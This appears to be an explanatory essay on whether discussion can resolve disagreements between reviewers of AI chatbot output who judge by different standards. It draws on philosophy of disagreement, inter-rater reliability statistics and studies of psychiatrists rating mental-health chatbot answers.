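# Can discussion settle disagreements about AI output when people judge it by different standards?

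## The parts of a dispute about an AI output

People judge AI output to train new models, compare products or decide whether a chatbot is fit for public use, and they often disagree. Sometimes one of them has misread the answer or has a fact wrong, and a correction settles the disagreement. But two people can also read the same answer correctly, know the same facts about it, and still reach opposite conclusions because they judge it by different standards. Philosophers have long argued over whether discussion can settle that kind of disagreement.

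Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gives an example in a 2026 opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government benefit but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer, here called Paula, passes the answer because the rules are accurate. Another, here called Frank, fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline.

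The case is hypothetical but realistic. Portugal opened a chatbot on its gov.pt portal in January 2025 that covers more than 2,300 public services, including retirement pensions, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). Anyone can use it without logging in. Bad answers from such systems can do damage. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark for public-sector information, cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which gave illegal advice in several areas of regulation.

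### Output, facts, standard, verdict

The *output* is whatever an AI system produces and people judge. Here it is a few sentences of text, but it could also be a program, a proof or a completed action such as a booking. The *verdict* is a person's overall judgment of the output, for example "acceptable" or "better than the other one". Facts about the output come between the two. In this case, the eligibility rules in the answer match the official ones, the answer omits the application deadline, and someone who relied on the answer alone could apply too late.

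These facts alone do not produce a verdict, however many there are. Scriven (1999) argues in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* that an evaluative conclusion usually needs factual premises, value premises and a step of synthesis that combines them. The *standard* supplies the values and the synthesis that turn facts about an output into a verdict. It consists of criteria, their weights, a threshold and the purpose they serve.

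A *criterion* is one respect in which people judge an output, such as accuracy or completeness. A *weight* is how much a criterion counts against the others. The *threshold* is the level an output must reach for someone to accept it. (Usage varies. The four-step summary on BetterEvaluation's *The application of the logic of evaluation to the real world* has evaluators choose criteria first and set "performance standards" afterwards, so "standard" there means roughly the threshold alone.)

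A small difference in how people weight criteria can reverse a verdict, even when they agree on the scores. Suppose Paula and Frank both give an answer 10 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 out of 10 for completeness, and both accept any answer that averages at least 7.5. Paula counts accuracy twice as heavily as completeness, so her average is (2 × 10 + 4) / 3 = 8, a pass. Frank weights the two equally and gets (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, a fail. In *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists*, Scriven (2000) advises evaluators not to go much beyond a ratio of two, because its effect is already huge.

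Differences elsewhere in the standard can split the reviewers just as well. If both weight the criteria equally but Paula accepts anything from 6 upwards, she passes the answer on her threshold alone. Or Paula may have only accuracy on her list, in which case the omission never enters her reckoning. Scriven warns about this: unless a list includes every significant criterion, something can score well on it and still be quite inferior. Frank, for his part, may not be averaging at all. On some criteria a failure is fatal whatever the other scores, and if a missing deadline is fatal for Frank, no amount of accuracy buys it back. (Scriven in fact rejects the weighted sum as a general method, partly because value does not rise evenly with performance. The arithmetic here only makes the parts visible.)

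The 4 for completeness also depends on what the answer is for. The answer is nearly complete if it is meant to tell people whether they qualify, but if it is meant to get an eligible person the money, it lacks something that the person may be unable to put right later. The standard should therefore include the purpose, which explains why each criterion is on the list and why it has the weight it does. Tallam wants someone with the authority to do so to decide what citizens are meant to get done with the chatbot's help before anyone counts passes.

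Published standards do not always decide the case either. *CIVI* tests models on 4,097 multiple-choice questions and also records how they search for sources. On a multiple-choice question about eligibility, a model gets the point for picking the right option even if it doesn't mention a deadline, which is close to how Paula judges. *RADAR* (2026), whose scenarios include unemployment and maternity benefits, assesses whether guidance is correct, specific, based on official sources and expressed with the right degree of certainty. Frank could argue that guidance without the deadline is not specific, and Paula could reply that it is specific about the question the citizen asked.

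People who seem to agree on every fact often still differ over one. Paula and Frank might differ over how many applicants would miss the deadline, or whether the portal displays it on the next page. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson separated disagreement in belief, about how things are, from disagreement in attitude, about what to favour, and held that moral disputes almost always contain both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a union and a company arguing over wages disagree about the cost of living and the firm's earnings as well as about the raise. Stevenson also held that the parties can agree on all the facts they have considered and still not resolve the issue, because their aims diverge. If Paula and Frank found out that one applicant in ten would miss the deadline, Paula could accept the figure and still hold that the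 application form is the place to announce deadlines.

The point does not depend on Stevenson's theory of ethics. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) makes the same point about planning decisions, where people may agree on how a new industrial development would affect the environment but disagree on whether those effects outweigh the economic benefits.

### What "resolved" can mean

If a team leader tells Paula and Frank to resolve their disagreement, the leader most likely wants them to agree on a verdict. *Splitting a Difference of Opinion* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2016) describes nine possible outcomes of a discussion in which each side defends its own position, and counts three of them as full resolutions. In two of these, one party gives up its position and accepts the other's. In the third, both parties withdraw their own positions but still doubt the other's. Paula and Frank might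 do that if they noticed that nobody had ever told them what the answer was for. This would resolve their disagreement but leave them without a verdict on the answer.

Agreement on a standard applies to later answers as well as the current one. It is also separate from agreement on a verdict, as *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) shows with a dispute over a rainforest road in northern Australia. One group wanted to keep the road because they put the local community's needs first. Another group put the environment first and also wanted to keep the road, because they believed tourism would make more people care about the forest. A further group also put the environment first, but wanted the road closed because they believed it did harm. So people can share a verdict without sharing a standard, and they can share a leading value and still reach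 opposite verdicts because they disagree about the facts.

The parties may instead agree on a procedure, such as a vote, an average or a ruling by a supervisor. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 conference papers in which people judged long texts written by AI. About 30% of the papers explained how the researchers had dealt with disagreements, and most of those used such a procedure. Majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and some process of reaching consensus (17%). A vote gives the team a result to record, but Paula and Frank may still disagree after a third reviewer breaks the tie.

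Finally, they may agree only on exactly what divides them. *A Quick Ontology of Agreement*, a post adapted from a 1968 text by the strategist Herman Kahn, calls it second-order agreement when the parties agree on why they disagree. To reach it, Kahn suggested that each party explain the disagreement to a third person until both accept the joint explanation. Robert Taylor, who managed computer researchers at the US defence agency ARPA and at Xerox PARC, had a related test. According to *The Xerox Parc/ARPA version of the intellectual Turing test*, he called a disagreement class 2 if each side could state the other's view to the other's satisfaction, and class 1 if they just yelled. In the chatbot case, Paula and Frank might agree that the answer gets the rules right but leaves out the deadline. They might also agree that they judge it differently because Paula thinks its purpose is to say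 who qualifies, while Frank thinks its purpose is to get people their benefit.

That can be the most useful resolution, though it may look like a poor one, because the agency learns which decision it has failed to make. Tallam argues that when reviewers split over competing priorities, the institution should make the choice rather than leave it to a majority of hired labellers.

### Agreement without reasons

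Now suppose that Frank gives way because it is late on Friday, Paula is his manager, and 300 answers are still in the queue. The record shows two passes, but Frank has learned nothing that bears on whether a missing deadline matters. A *rational resolution* is one that the parties reach through reasons each has grounds to accept. This dispute did not get one, because Frank changed his verdict out of pressure and tiredness. Someone who reads the record later could mistake the two passes for two independent judgments.

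Whether one person should defer to another depends partly on what they disagree about. If Paula used to run the benefits office and tells Frank that the ministry abolished the deadline last month, he should probably believe her about that fact, because she knows the subject. But her rank gives him no reason to think that omissions are unimportant.

From outside, a reasoned agreement and a coerced one can look identical. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that it is hard to evaluate the content of a consensus without looking at how people reached it, and they cite critics who see pressure to conform even in orderly deliberation. The pressure can also come from a model. Tallam describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers labelled subjective material with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions made the workers more confident and drew their choices towards the model's, but did not make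 them faster. Even agreement free of any pressure does not prove quality, since, as Tallam notes, five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree with each other very consistently.

Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish resolving a difference of opinion from settling it. A vote or a throw of the dice can settle a dispute about whether an answer is good, but it does not rationally resolve it. People can still have good reasons for settling. One party can argue that a compromise would achieve something and further argument would not, and the other can accept that reasoning. They then agree rationally on a procedure while still disagreeing about the answer.

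### Where these disputes arise

Developers pay *raters*, people who judge outputs as part of an evaluation, to compare answers, and then train models towards the answers the raters preferred. Models now do some of this rating too. If half the raters judge like Paula and half like Frank, the model gets inconsistent training on deadlines. Benchmark designers also have to choose between standards when they decide what earns a point. In expert review, people's standards can depend on their roles. An official knows whether the answer quotes a rule accurately, a citizen knows whether the instructions are possible to follow, and in Tallam's view neither can replace the other. Teams face the same disagreement before a release, when somebody has to decide whether a chatbot that omits deadlines can go live. People who use the same model for very different work also argue in public about whether it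 is any good.

Often nobody has justified the standard. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined, 98% named the criteria, but only about half justified choosing them, and only about half included the guidelines that told raters how to apply them. Mei and colleagues coded leniently, giving a paper credit for reporting anything at all on a point. A rubric, or written list of criteria, would at least have told Paula whether omissions count.

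### The old maxim

A Latin maxim, *contra principia negantem non est disputandum*, says that "against one who denies the principles, there can be no debate". The wording is not Aristotle's, but he makes a similar remark in the *Physics*, which The Logic Museum gives in Greek and English, that the geometer has nothing more to say to someone who denies the principles of geometry. The medieval philosopher Duns Scotus and the English jurist Edward Coke both used versions of the maxim. Coke considered a legal maxim to be a proposition that everyone must grant without proof.

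To give someone a reason is to cite something that they accept, or can come to accept, and that they consider relevant to the question. Frank says that an answer should tell citizens what they need in order to get the benefit. If Paula denies this, he needs a further reason, perhaps that the ministry built the chatbot to help more people claim. If she denies that the ministry's aim matters to her review, he needs another. Unless he reaches a point that she accepts, he has nothing to argue from. Fogelin (1985) gave this idea its modern form in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, where he held that argument depends on shared beliefs, preferences and procedures.

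The maxim can also be used to dismiss an opponent, because whoever invokes it decides what counts as a principle. King James VI of Scotland quoted it against a doubter of witchcraft in his *Daemonologie* of 1597, but then offered proofs from Scripture and from confessions, so he evidently thought the matter could be discussed. Karl Popper rejected the idea that people cannot rationally discuss fundamentals, which he called the myth of the framework.

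People seem to need something in common even to have a dispute. According to *Disagreement without belief* (Shemmer and Bex-Priestley, 2021), people disagree only if they have a common project whose standards give at least one of them reason to change. If Paula were checking the text for the legal department and Frank were testing it on applicants, they could give it different marks without disagreeing. In fact, they have a good deal in common and disagree about only one omission. Both would presumably fail an answer that got the eligibility rules wrong, and both can see that the chatbot exists to serve citizens.

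So it is far from obvious that either of them denies a principle in the maxim's sense. The maxim requires the parties to share principles but doesn't specify which ones or how many. They may need the same weights and threshold before argument can make progress, or a common purpose may be enough. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe an even weaker form of agreement, in which each side recognises the other's value as legitimate without giving it priority.

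## Telling a difference in standards from a mistake or a difference in wording

The dispute between Paula and Frank is easy to classify because the example states what each of them is thinking. Real reviewers often record only that one passed the output and the other failed it. One of them may have skipped a line, they may use a word like "accurate" differently, or they may want different things from the chatbot. A shared definition fixes a difference in wording, but it does little for reviewers who disagree about what the chatbot is for.

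### Banning the contested word

In a story the American philosopher William James published in 1907, people disagree about whether a man walking around a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk. The squirrel moves as he does, so the trunk is always between them. James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is always in front of it. The disagreement ends once people distinguish these two meanings.

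David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a test for whether a dispute is verbal. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means. The test doesn't require definitions, because people often can't define the words they use. Instead, the parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The new sentence has to be part of the original dispute, which means roughly that settling it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. The dispute was about more than a word if they find such a sentence, and was probably verbal if they don't.

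People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, so their dispute is not verbal. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that, without the word "planet", they disagree only about how astronomers should use it. Chalmers does not count that as a remaining part of the dispute, because it bears on Pluto only through the word's meaning.

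Suppose Paula calls the chatbot's answer accurate and Frank says it isn't. They stop using "accurate" and obvious substitutes such as "correct". Paula says that every statement in the answer matches the official rules, and Frank agrees. Frank says that someone who reads only this answer may think there is nothing else to know, and Paula agrees. If they continue and find nothing to dispute, they were using the word in two ways, Paula for the statements in the text and Frank for the beliefs it leaves in a reader. Chalmers suggests giving such senses separate labels, so that Paula and Frank can both say the answer is accurate₁ but not accurate₂.

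The ban may also expose a factual mistake, because the two sides will still disagree about a sentence that somebody can check. Paula may think no reader would take the answer to be complete, which the agency can test by showing it to some readers. Or she may say that the deadline is in the last line, in which case one side has misread the screen.

Banning the word "good", together with "acceptable" and "pass", does not settle Paula and Frank's disagreement. They still agree about what the answer contains and what could happen to a citizen who relies on it, but Frank holds that the chatbot should tell people everything they need to get the money, and Paula denies it. Separating "good" into good₁ (it tells people whether they qualify) and good₂ (it gets them the benefit) does not settle the disagreement either. They can agree that the answer is good₁ but not good₂ and still disagree about which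 of these should decide whether the public sees it, so they have a difference in standards.

Paula and Frank could ban "should" as well, but then the test would no longer be informative. Chalmers points out that if a language's only moral word were "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a moral disagreement they still had. He calls a dispute *bedrock* when it is substantive but nobody can restate it in more basic terms, and he thinks "ought" gives rise to such disputes. Few words do. For example, if people agree on everything else about an object but still argue over whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". Paula and Frank also have plenty to discuss before they reach bedrock, such as what the ministry wants from the chatbot and where else citizens would see the deadline.

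If a dispute really is merely verbal, Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, the right thing would be to declare it over. That works for a conversation about a squirrel, but Chalmers notes that words can have practical consequences in laws and contracts, and the same is true of rating forms. If a form includes the question "Is the answer accurate?", Paula's yes and Frank's no will be recorded as a disagreement about the answer, even though they don't disagree about it.

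### Patterns in the ratings

Nobody can hold that conversation over each of several thousand outputs. Evaluators therefore look for patterns in the verdicts, usually starting with a statistic for inter-rater reliability. The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters the raters, since two people who accept most outputs will often agree by luck. The most common correction for a pair of raters who sort things into categories, according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, is Cohen's kappa:

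kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 outputs.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| A rejects | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 70 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.70. If A accepted 65% and B accepted 45% without regard to the content, they would both accept 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.2925 of the outputs and both reject 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.485. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485), or about 0.42, which means the raters achieved about 42% of the agreement available beyond chance.

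The split in the 30 disagreements is more informative than the 0.42. If two equally careful raters made random slips, their disagreements would split roughly 15 to 15, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur only about three times in 10,000. A different threshold explains it much better. If B only set a higher bar than A, all of B's 45 acceptances would be among A's 65, and the disagreements would split 20 to 0. Five random slips in each direction would make that 25 to 5. *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* describes a measure of this imbalance called the bias index, which is the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the number of cases. Here it is (25 − 5) / 100 = 0.20, and it would be zero if both raters accepted equally often.

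A lean shows a systematic difference between the raters, but the cause can be a mistake. If A never scrolls to the end of long answers, A will miss the errors there and accept too many. Raters with different standards can also split evenly. If A cares most about accuracy and B about completeness, each will accept some outputs that the other rejects, and the disagreements may balance by accident. Someone has to read the 25 outputs that only A accepted and see what they have in common. If most of them omit a deadline, that is worth asking A and B about.

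Kappa can mislead when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose two raters both accept 90 outputs out of 100, each accepts another five alone, and they reject none together. They agree 90% of the time, but 90.5% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is about −0.05.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* to measure agreement between raters. It estimates the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the outputs, rather than from differences between raters and noise. A value of 0.27 means about 27%. By a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are excellent. The value also drops when the outputs are very similar, because there is little real difference to detect.

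*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement among any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In one of his examples, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095.

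When Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, the raters disagree more than chance would predict. Krippendorff attributes such values to systematic disagreement or sampling error. A constant difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative, even if neither rater likes what the other dislikes. If one rater gives each of ten outputs a 4 and the other gives each a 2, alpha is −0.9 when only identical scores count as agreement, though neither has ranked any output above another. Kappa for the same scores is 0, because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own scores, whereas alpha pools everyone's scores. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes separate measures for systematic and random disagreement, partly to help researchers write better instructions for raters.

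Perhaps the most useful check is to have the raters judge the same outputs twice. If Paula contradicts her own earlier verdicts as often as she contradicts Frank's, their disagreements may be mostly noise. If each of them repeats their own verdicts and they still disagree, the disagreement comes from a stable difference between them.

This check is easy to run with AI raters. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had four models rate the safety of chatbots in 90 simulated conversations, and ran each model five times. Each model's ratings were consistent across its own runs, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, but the alpha between models was only 0.78, so much of their disagreement was stable. These results don't show whether the models applied different standards or some of them kept making the same error.

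### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, combined such statistics with interviews. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated each answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

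Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to 0.223 to 0.556, which is fair at best. The factor "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which measures how clearly the answer conveys the limits of an AI and says when the user needs a professional, had the lowest values, with an alpha of −0.203. Three other alphas were slightly negative, but their confidence intervals included zero.

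The psychiatrists disagreed most on high-stakes topics. Their scores differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.598 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, and the six most disputed answers all concerned those topics. In their data, however, the average for answers about hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602.

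These gaps are about half a point on a five-point scale, smaller than one would expect from the coefficients. On severity of harm, for example, the three psychiatrists' average scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, so all of them found most of the answers fairly safe. Because the answers varied so little, the intraclass correlation on that factor would probably have been low even if the psychiatrists had differed only slightly.

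The disagreement was lopsided, however, much like the 25 to 5 in the example above. The psychiatrist Jafari and colleagues call Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. On boundaries, Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and mostly passed answers that could not hurt anyone. B cared about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and not come back. C stressed cultural context and how little a chatbot knows about the person it is talking to. For that reason, C gave high marks for boundaries only when an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, an answer's boundaries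 were good enough if it did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Chalmers's test supports part of this. If A and C stop using the word "boundaries", they can presumably agree on whether a given answer mentions that it comes from an AI, but they will still disagree about whether it has to, which makes this a difference in standards.

But the wording of the rubric may have contributed to the gap. An answer earns a 2 for boundaries if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. It earns a 4 if it clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when warranted. An answer that doesn't mention being an AI, gives only general advice and refers the user to a doctor matches half of each description. A rater who goes by the missing statement will give it a 2, and one who goes by the referral will give it a 4. A and C produced this combination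 163 times. C's reading is closer to the literal wording of the rubric. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap comes from clinical philosophy and how much from an ambiguous scale.

Jafari and colleagues take C's high scores on the two harm factors, 4.73 and 4.78, to mean that C saw more danger in the answers than the others did, and they cite this as evidence of a unified outlook. On their scales, though, 5 stands for no foreseeable harm and no likelihood of it, so by that reading C thought the answers safer than A and B did. More likely, C was strict about disclaimers and empathy and lenient about harm. That could still be a coherent outlook, but not the one Jafari and colleagues describe. C might instead have used the scales backwards, but then C would have judged ordinary chatbot answers to be nearly lethal on average, which is hard to believe.

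### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement, and they doubt that adjudication (a ruling by a designated person) could either, but they did not test this. Before the rating began, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales and discussing practice examples on which their scores differed. They then rated the 360 answers alone and never discussed any of them together. An interviewer asked each of them about cases of disagreement, but they had no chance to answer one another. The disagreement persisted after the 90-minute briefing, but nobody knows whether it would have persisted if they had spent an afternoon discussing the answers that A scored 4 and C scored 2. In their limitations section, Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might address some of the differences in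 outlook.

One of their three reasons for scepticism is that long discussion might produce conformity instead of independent professional judgment. That is a real risk, as when Frank gives in to Paula because she is his manager, but it does not rule out people agreeing for good reasons.

The next claim, that adjudication would force one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy, seems too strong. A could accept that a chatbot should identify itself as an AI and still put safety first. C can even argue from A's own concern, because C thinks that a user's isolation and lack of other people to consult affect the risk. If an isolated user might take the chatbot for a professional, A has a safety reason to want the reminder that it is an AI. A might reject this argument, but would not have to change philosophies to accept it.

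Finally, Jafari and colleagues hold that adjudication presupposes a correct answer that discussion can reveal, and they doubt there is one. B said in the interview, "There's no blood test for a good response." But people can settle on a standard for a particular job without believing it was correct all along. Psychiatrists could agree to require a disclaimer from public chatbots for the same sort of reason that road planners agree on a speed limit.

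There was only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A, B and C also differed in specialty and had four, thirteen and eight years of clinical experience. Each scored every answer only once, so nobody knows how closely any of them would have matched their own scores a second time.

Some evidence suggests that the split is not limited to these three. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, and that the responses were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. It gives no figures for the split. A poll like this can show that disagreement is widespread, but it can't show whether discussion would settle it, because the psychiatrists were voting and not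 trying to persuade each other.

Clinicians elsewhere have agreed much better on a similar task. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, six clinicians rated the same 90 conversations about suicide risk as the models did, with three clinicians on each conversation. After training and calibration, they filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their alpha was 0.77. The rubric had also settled the question that divided A and C in advance, by classifying a chatbot's failure to disclose its AI status or remind the user of it as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm.

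In an earlier round of the same project, an evaluation called VERA-MH, 15 clinicians rated 75 conversations with an older rubric, and any two clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) attributes this to limited training and to response options that were hard to tell apart. The rate was 25% in the later study, but the conversations and raters had changed as well as the training and rubric, so the improvement can't be clearly attributed to any one change. A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), credits narrower questions and a step-by-step flow structure with helping clinicians and AI judges to agree.

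This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that experts in this field cannot agree. All six clinicians worked for one company, Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared culture and shared guidelines may have inflated their agreement. The clinicians also received feedback after every 30 conversations. When they disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

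An alpha of 0.77 measures how consistently people apply a rule, and people can apply a rule they would not have chosen. C could mark a missing disclaimer as merely suboptimal, as the form requires, and still think it a serious failing. The clinicians' agreement shows that a shared rubric can bring verdicts in this field closer together, but neither study tested whether discussion could have led A and C to share a standard. Jafari and colleagues also recommend keeping expert disagreement in the data instead of averaging it away, which may be sound advice even if the disagreement can be resolved.

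### Agreement that hides a difference

People can reach the same verdict by different standards, as in the dispute over the rainforest road. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *divergence*, a difference between people's judgments of a thing, from *misalignment*, a difference in how they represent it. Early astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe represented the heavens very differently from those who put the sun there, but both models gave similar predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky. Anyone who compared only the predictions would have concluded that the two groups agreed.

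Oktar and colleagues give a modern example about compulsory vaccination. One person thinks vaccines come from scientific research, and another thinks companies develop them for profit. Both may support a mandate if each trusts the institutions they consider responsible. Two people who both credit scientific research may still disagree about the mandate because one of them distrusts academics. A researcher who asked only where vaccines come from would find that these two people agree, and could not explain why they disagree about the mandate.

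Evaluators can also agree on every answer while holding different standards. Suppose every answer in a batch gives both the eligibility rules and the deadline, and Paula and Frank pass them all. The agency records perfect agreement but hasn't learned how they would judge an answer without a deadline. If it takes the agreement as proof of a shared standard, it will be surprised when the dispute arises later. Chalmers describes a counterpart in language, merely verbal agreement, in which two people accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. Paula and Frank may both call answers "accurate" for years before discovering that they have been checking different things.

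One way to measure misalignment between people is to have them judge how similar various items are and compare the patterns in their judgments. Paula might group two answers because both get the rules right, while Frank separates them because only one would get a citizen to the office in time. Jafari and colleagues did something roughly similar with the psychiatrists' data when they checked how each rater's scores on different factors correlated. The correlation between empathy and boundaries was 0.901 for B, 0.397 for A and 0.051 for C. Jafari and colleagues infer that the raters have different ideas of how the factors relate. C's figure is weak evidence for this, however, because C gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries, which left little variation to correlate with the empathy scores.

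A more direct method is to choose cases that people would judge differently under the suspected standards. Oktar and colleagues point out that most observations of the stars fitted both pictures of the universe, but the cycles of Venus could favour one over the other. For the chatbot, the agency could write two answers about the same benefit, one with the correct rules but no deadline, and one with the deadline but a small error in the rules. If Paula prefers the first and Frank the second, the agency has found the difference before a member of the public comes across it.

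## The argument that reasoning fails without shared standards, and the replies

Once the agency knows that Paula and Frank judge by different standards, it could let them argue it out. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin claimed that this is pointless for some disagreements. Fogelin, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, was writing about courses that teach students to assess everyday arguments. He thought these courses promised too much when they took on topics like abortion. Philosophers have been replying to his essay for forty years.

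### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin starts with an example about a shopping trip. A driver says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, because the ice cream will melt. The driver mentions the traffic at that time of day, and the other person points out that it is Saturday.

1. People argue by citing facts that the other side already knows, or by arranging those facts so that their significance becomes clear. Both people in the car know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to stinking fish. They don't mention this, but every reason they give depends on it.
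2. An exchange is *normal* when the parties broadly share beliefs and preferences, and also share procedures for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last year, they look it up.
3. Some of what they share consists of *framework propositions*, which people take for granted while they argue about other things. The reliability of official record books is one of these. Baseball fans would dismiss a general doubt about record books as bizarre.
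4. A *deep disagreement* arises when framework propositions clash. Opponents on abortion can agree about when the heartbeat begins, and even that human life is sacred, and still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Neither side has to be biased or confused.
5. It doesn't help to bring the framework propositions into the open, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. Someone who believes that a soul enters the fertilized egg holds this as part of a religious tradition.
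6. The parties therefore lack the background that argument needs. When Fogelin asks what rational procedures could resolve such a disagreement, his answer is "NONE". They can only try to persuade each other by other means.

Fogelin's other main example is affirmative action. Opponents of racial quotas say that quotas help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never profited from it. Defenders reply that the prejudice targeted a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The two sides could accept the same history and statistics and still disagree, because one assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other assumes that groups can have them too. Fogelin admits he sees no way to decide between them.

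Fogelin also limits his thesis. A disagreement can be heated, or endless because someone is stubborn, without being deep, and he does not say that deep disagreements are common. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the second coming is near may still be an expert on other matters, such as short-term leases. In a final note, Fogelin adds that deep disagreements can also come from different scales of preference. Paula and Frank's case is closer to this kind than to the abortion example.

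Step 5 seems the weakest. Beliefs that support one another are hard to dislodge, but people can still discuss them one at a time. Whether the argument works without that step depends on how one reads the argument. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, finds two readings in the literature. Many epistemologists take Fogelin to mean that framework propositions are a special kind of proposition that reasons can't reach. Scholars of argumentation more often take him to mean that the parties have too little in common to argue with. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, thinks Fogelin moved between these ideas without noticing.

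The difference matters for reviewers. If some propositions can't be supported or challenged with reasons, a disagreement over one of them makes the discussion fail, however much else the parties share. If the problem is a lack of common ground, its severity depends on how much they share. Fogelin writes that argument becomes impossible "to the extent" that the context becomes less normal, which suggests that two people who share nearly everything can still argue fairly well.

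### Hinges and basic principles

Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, compares the two main theories of what deep disagreements are about. In his example, Henry, an evangelical, believes on the authority of the Bible that the Earth is at most 6,000 years old, while his neighbour Richard, an atheist, believes the geologists.

One theory comes from *On Certainty*, the notes in which Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some of our convictions to hinges. Just as a door can turn only if its hinges stay fixed, people can question some things only if they leave others unquestioned. A historian who investigates a battle does not first check that the Earth existed at the time. Wittgenstein thought that a person's belief in having two hands is normally as certain as any evidence for it, so looking at the hands does not make the belief more certain. On this theory, a disagreement is deep when it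 concerns such a *hinge commitment*, directly or indirectly. Henry and Richard might argue about the age of a particular rock, but their underlying disagreement would be about the age of the Earth.

Henry and Richard both offer what they take to be evidence. Some hinge theorists hold that no reasons can count for or against a hinge, so they have to explain why both men are so mistaken about what they are doing. Others hold that hinges are rules, which are neither true nor false. Ranalli points out that it is then hard to see how anyone can disagree about them.

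The American philosopher Michael Lynch instead traces deep disagreements to *fundamental epistemic principles*, principles about which basic methods of forming beliefs to trust. For example, Richard holds that people should learn about the distant past from the fossil and historical record, while Henry holds that they should learn about it from the Bible. Such a principle is fundamental if nobody can show that its method is reliable without using that method. Philosophers call defending a method this way *epistemic circularity*.

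Suppose someone asks Richard why he trusts inferences from rocks and fossils. He might say that geologists have used them to correctly predict what they would find elsewhere. But to conclude from those successes that the method is reliable in general, he has to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the kind of reasoning he was asked to defend. Henry might say that the Bible is the word of God and cite the Bible to show it. Each man's defence will satisfy anyone who already trusts his method, but it gives the other man no reason to change.

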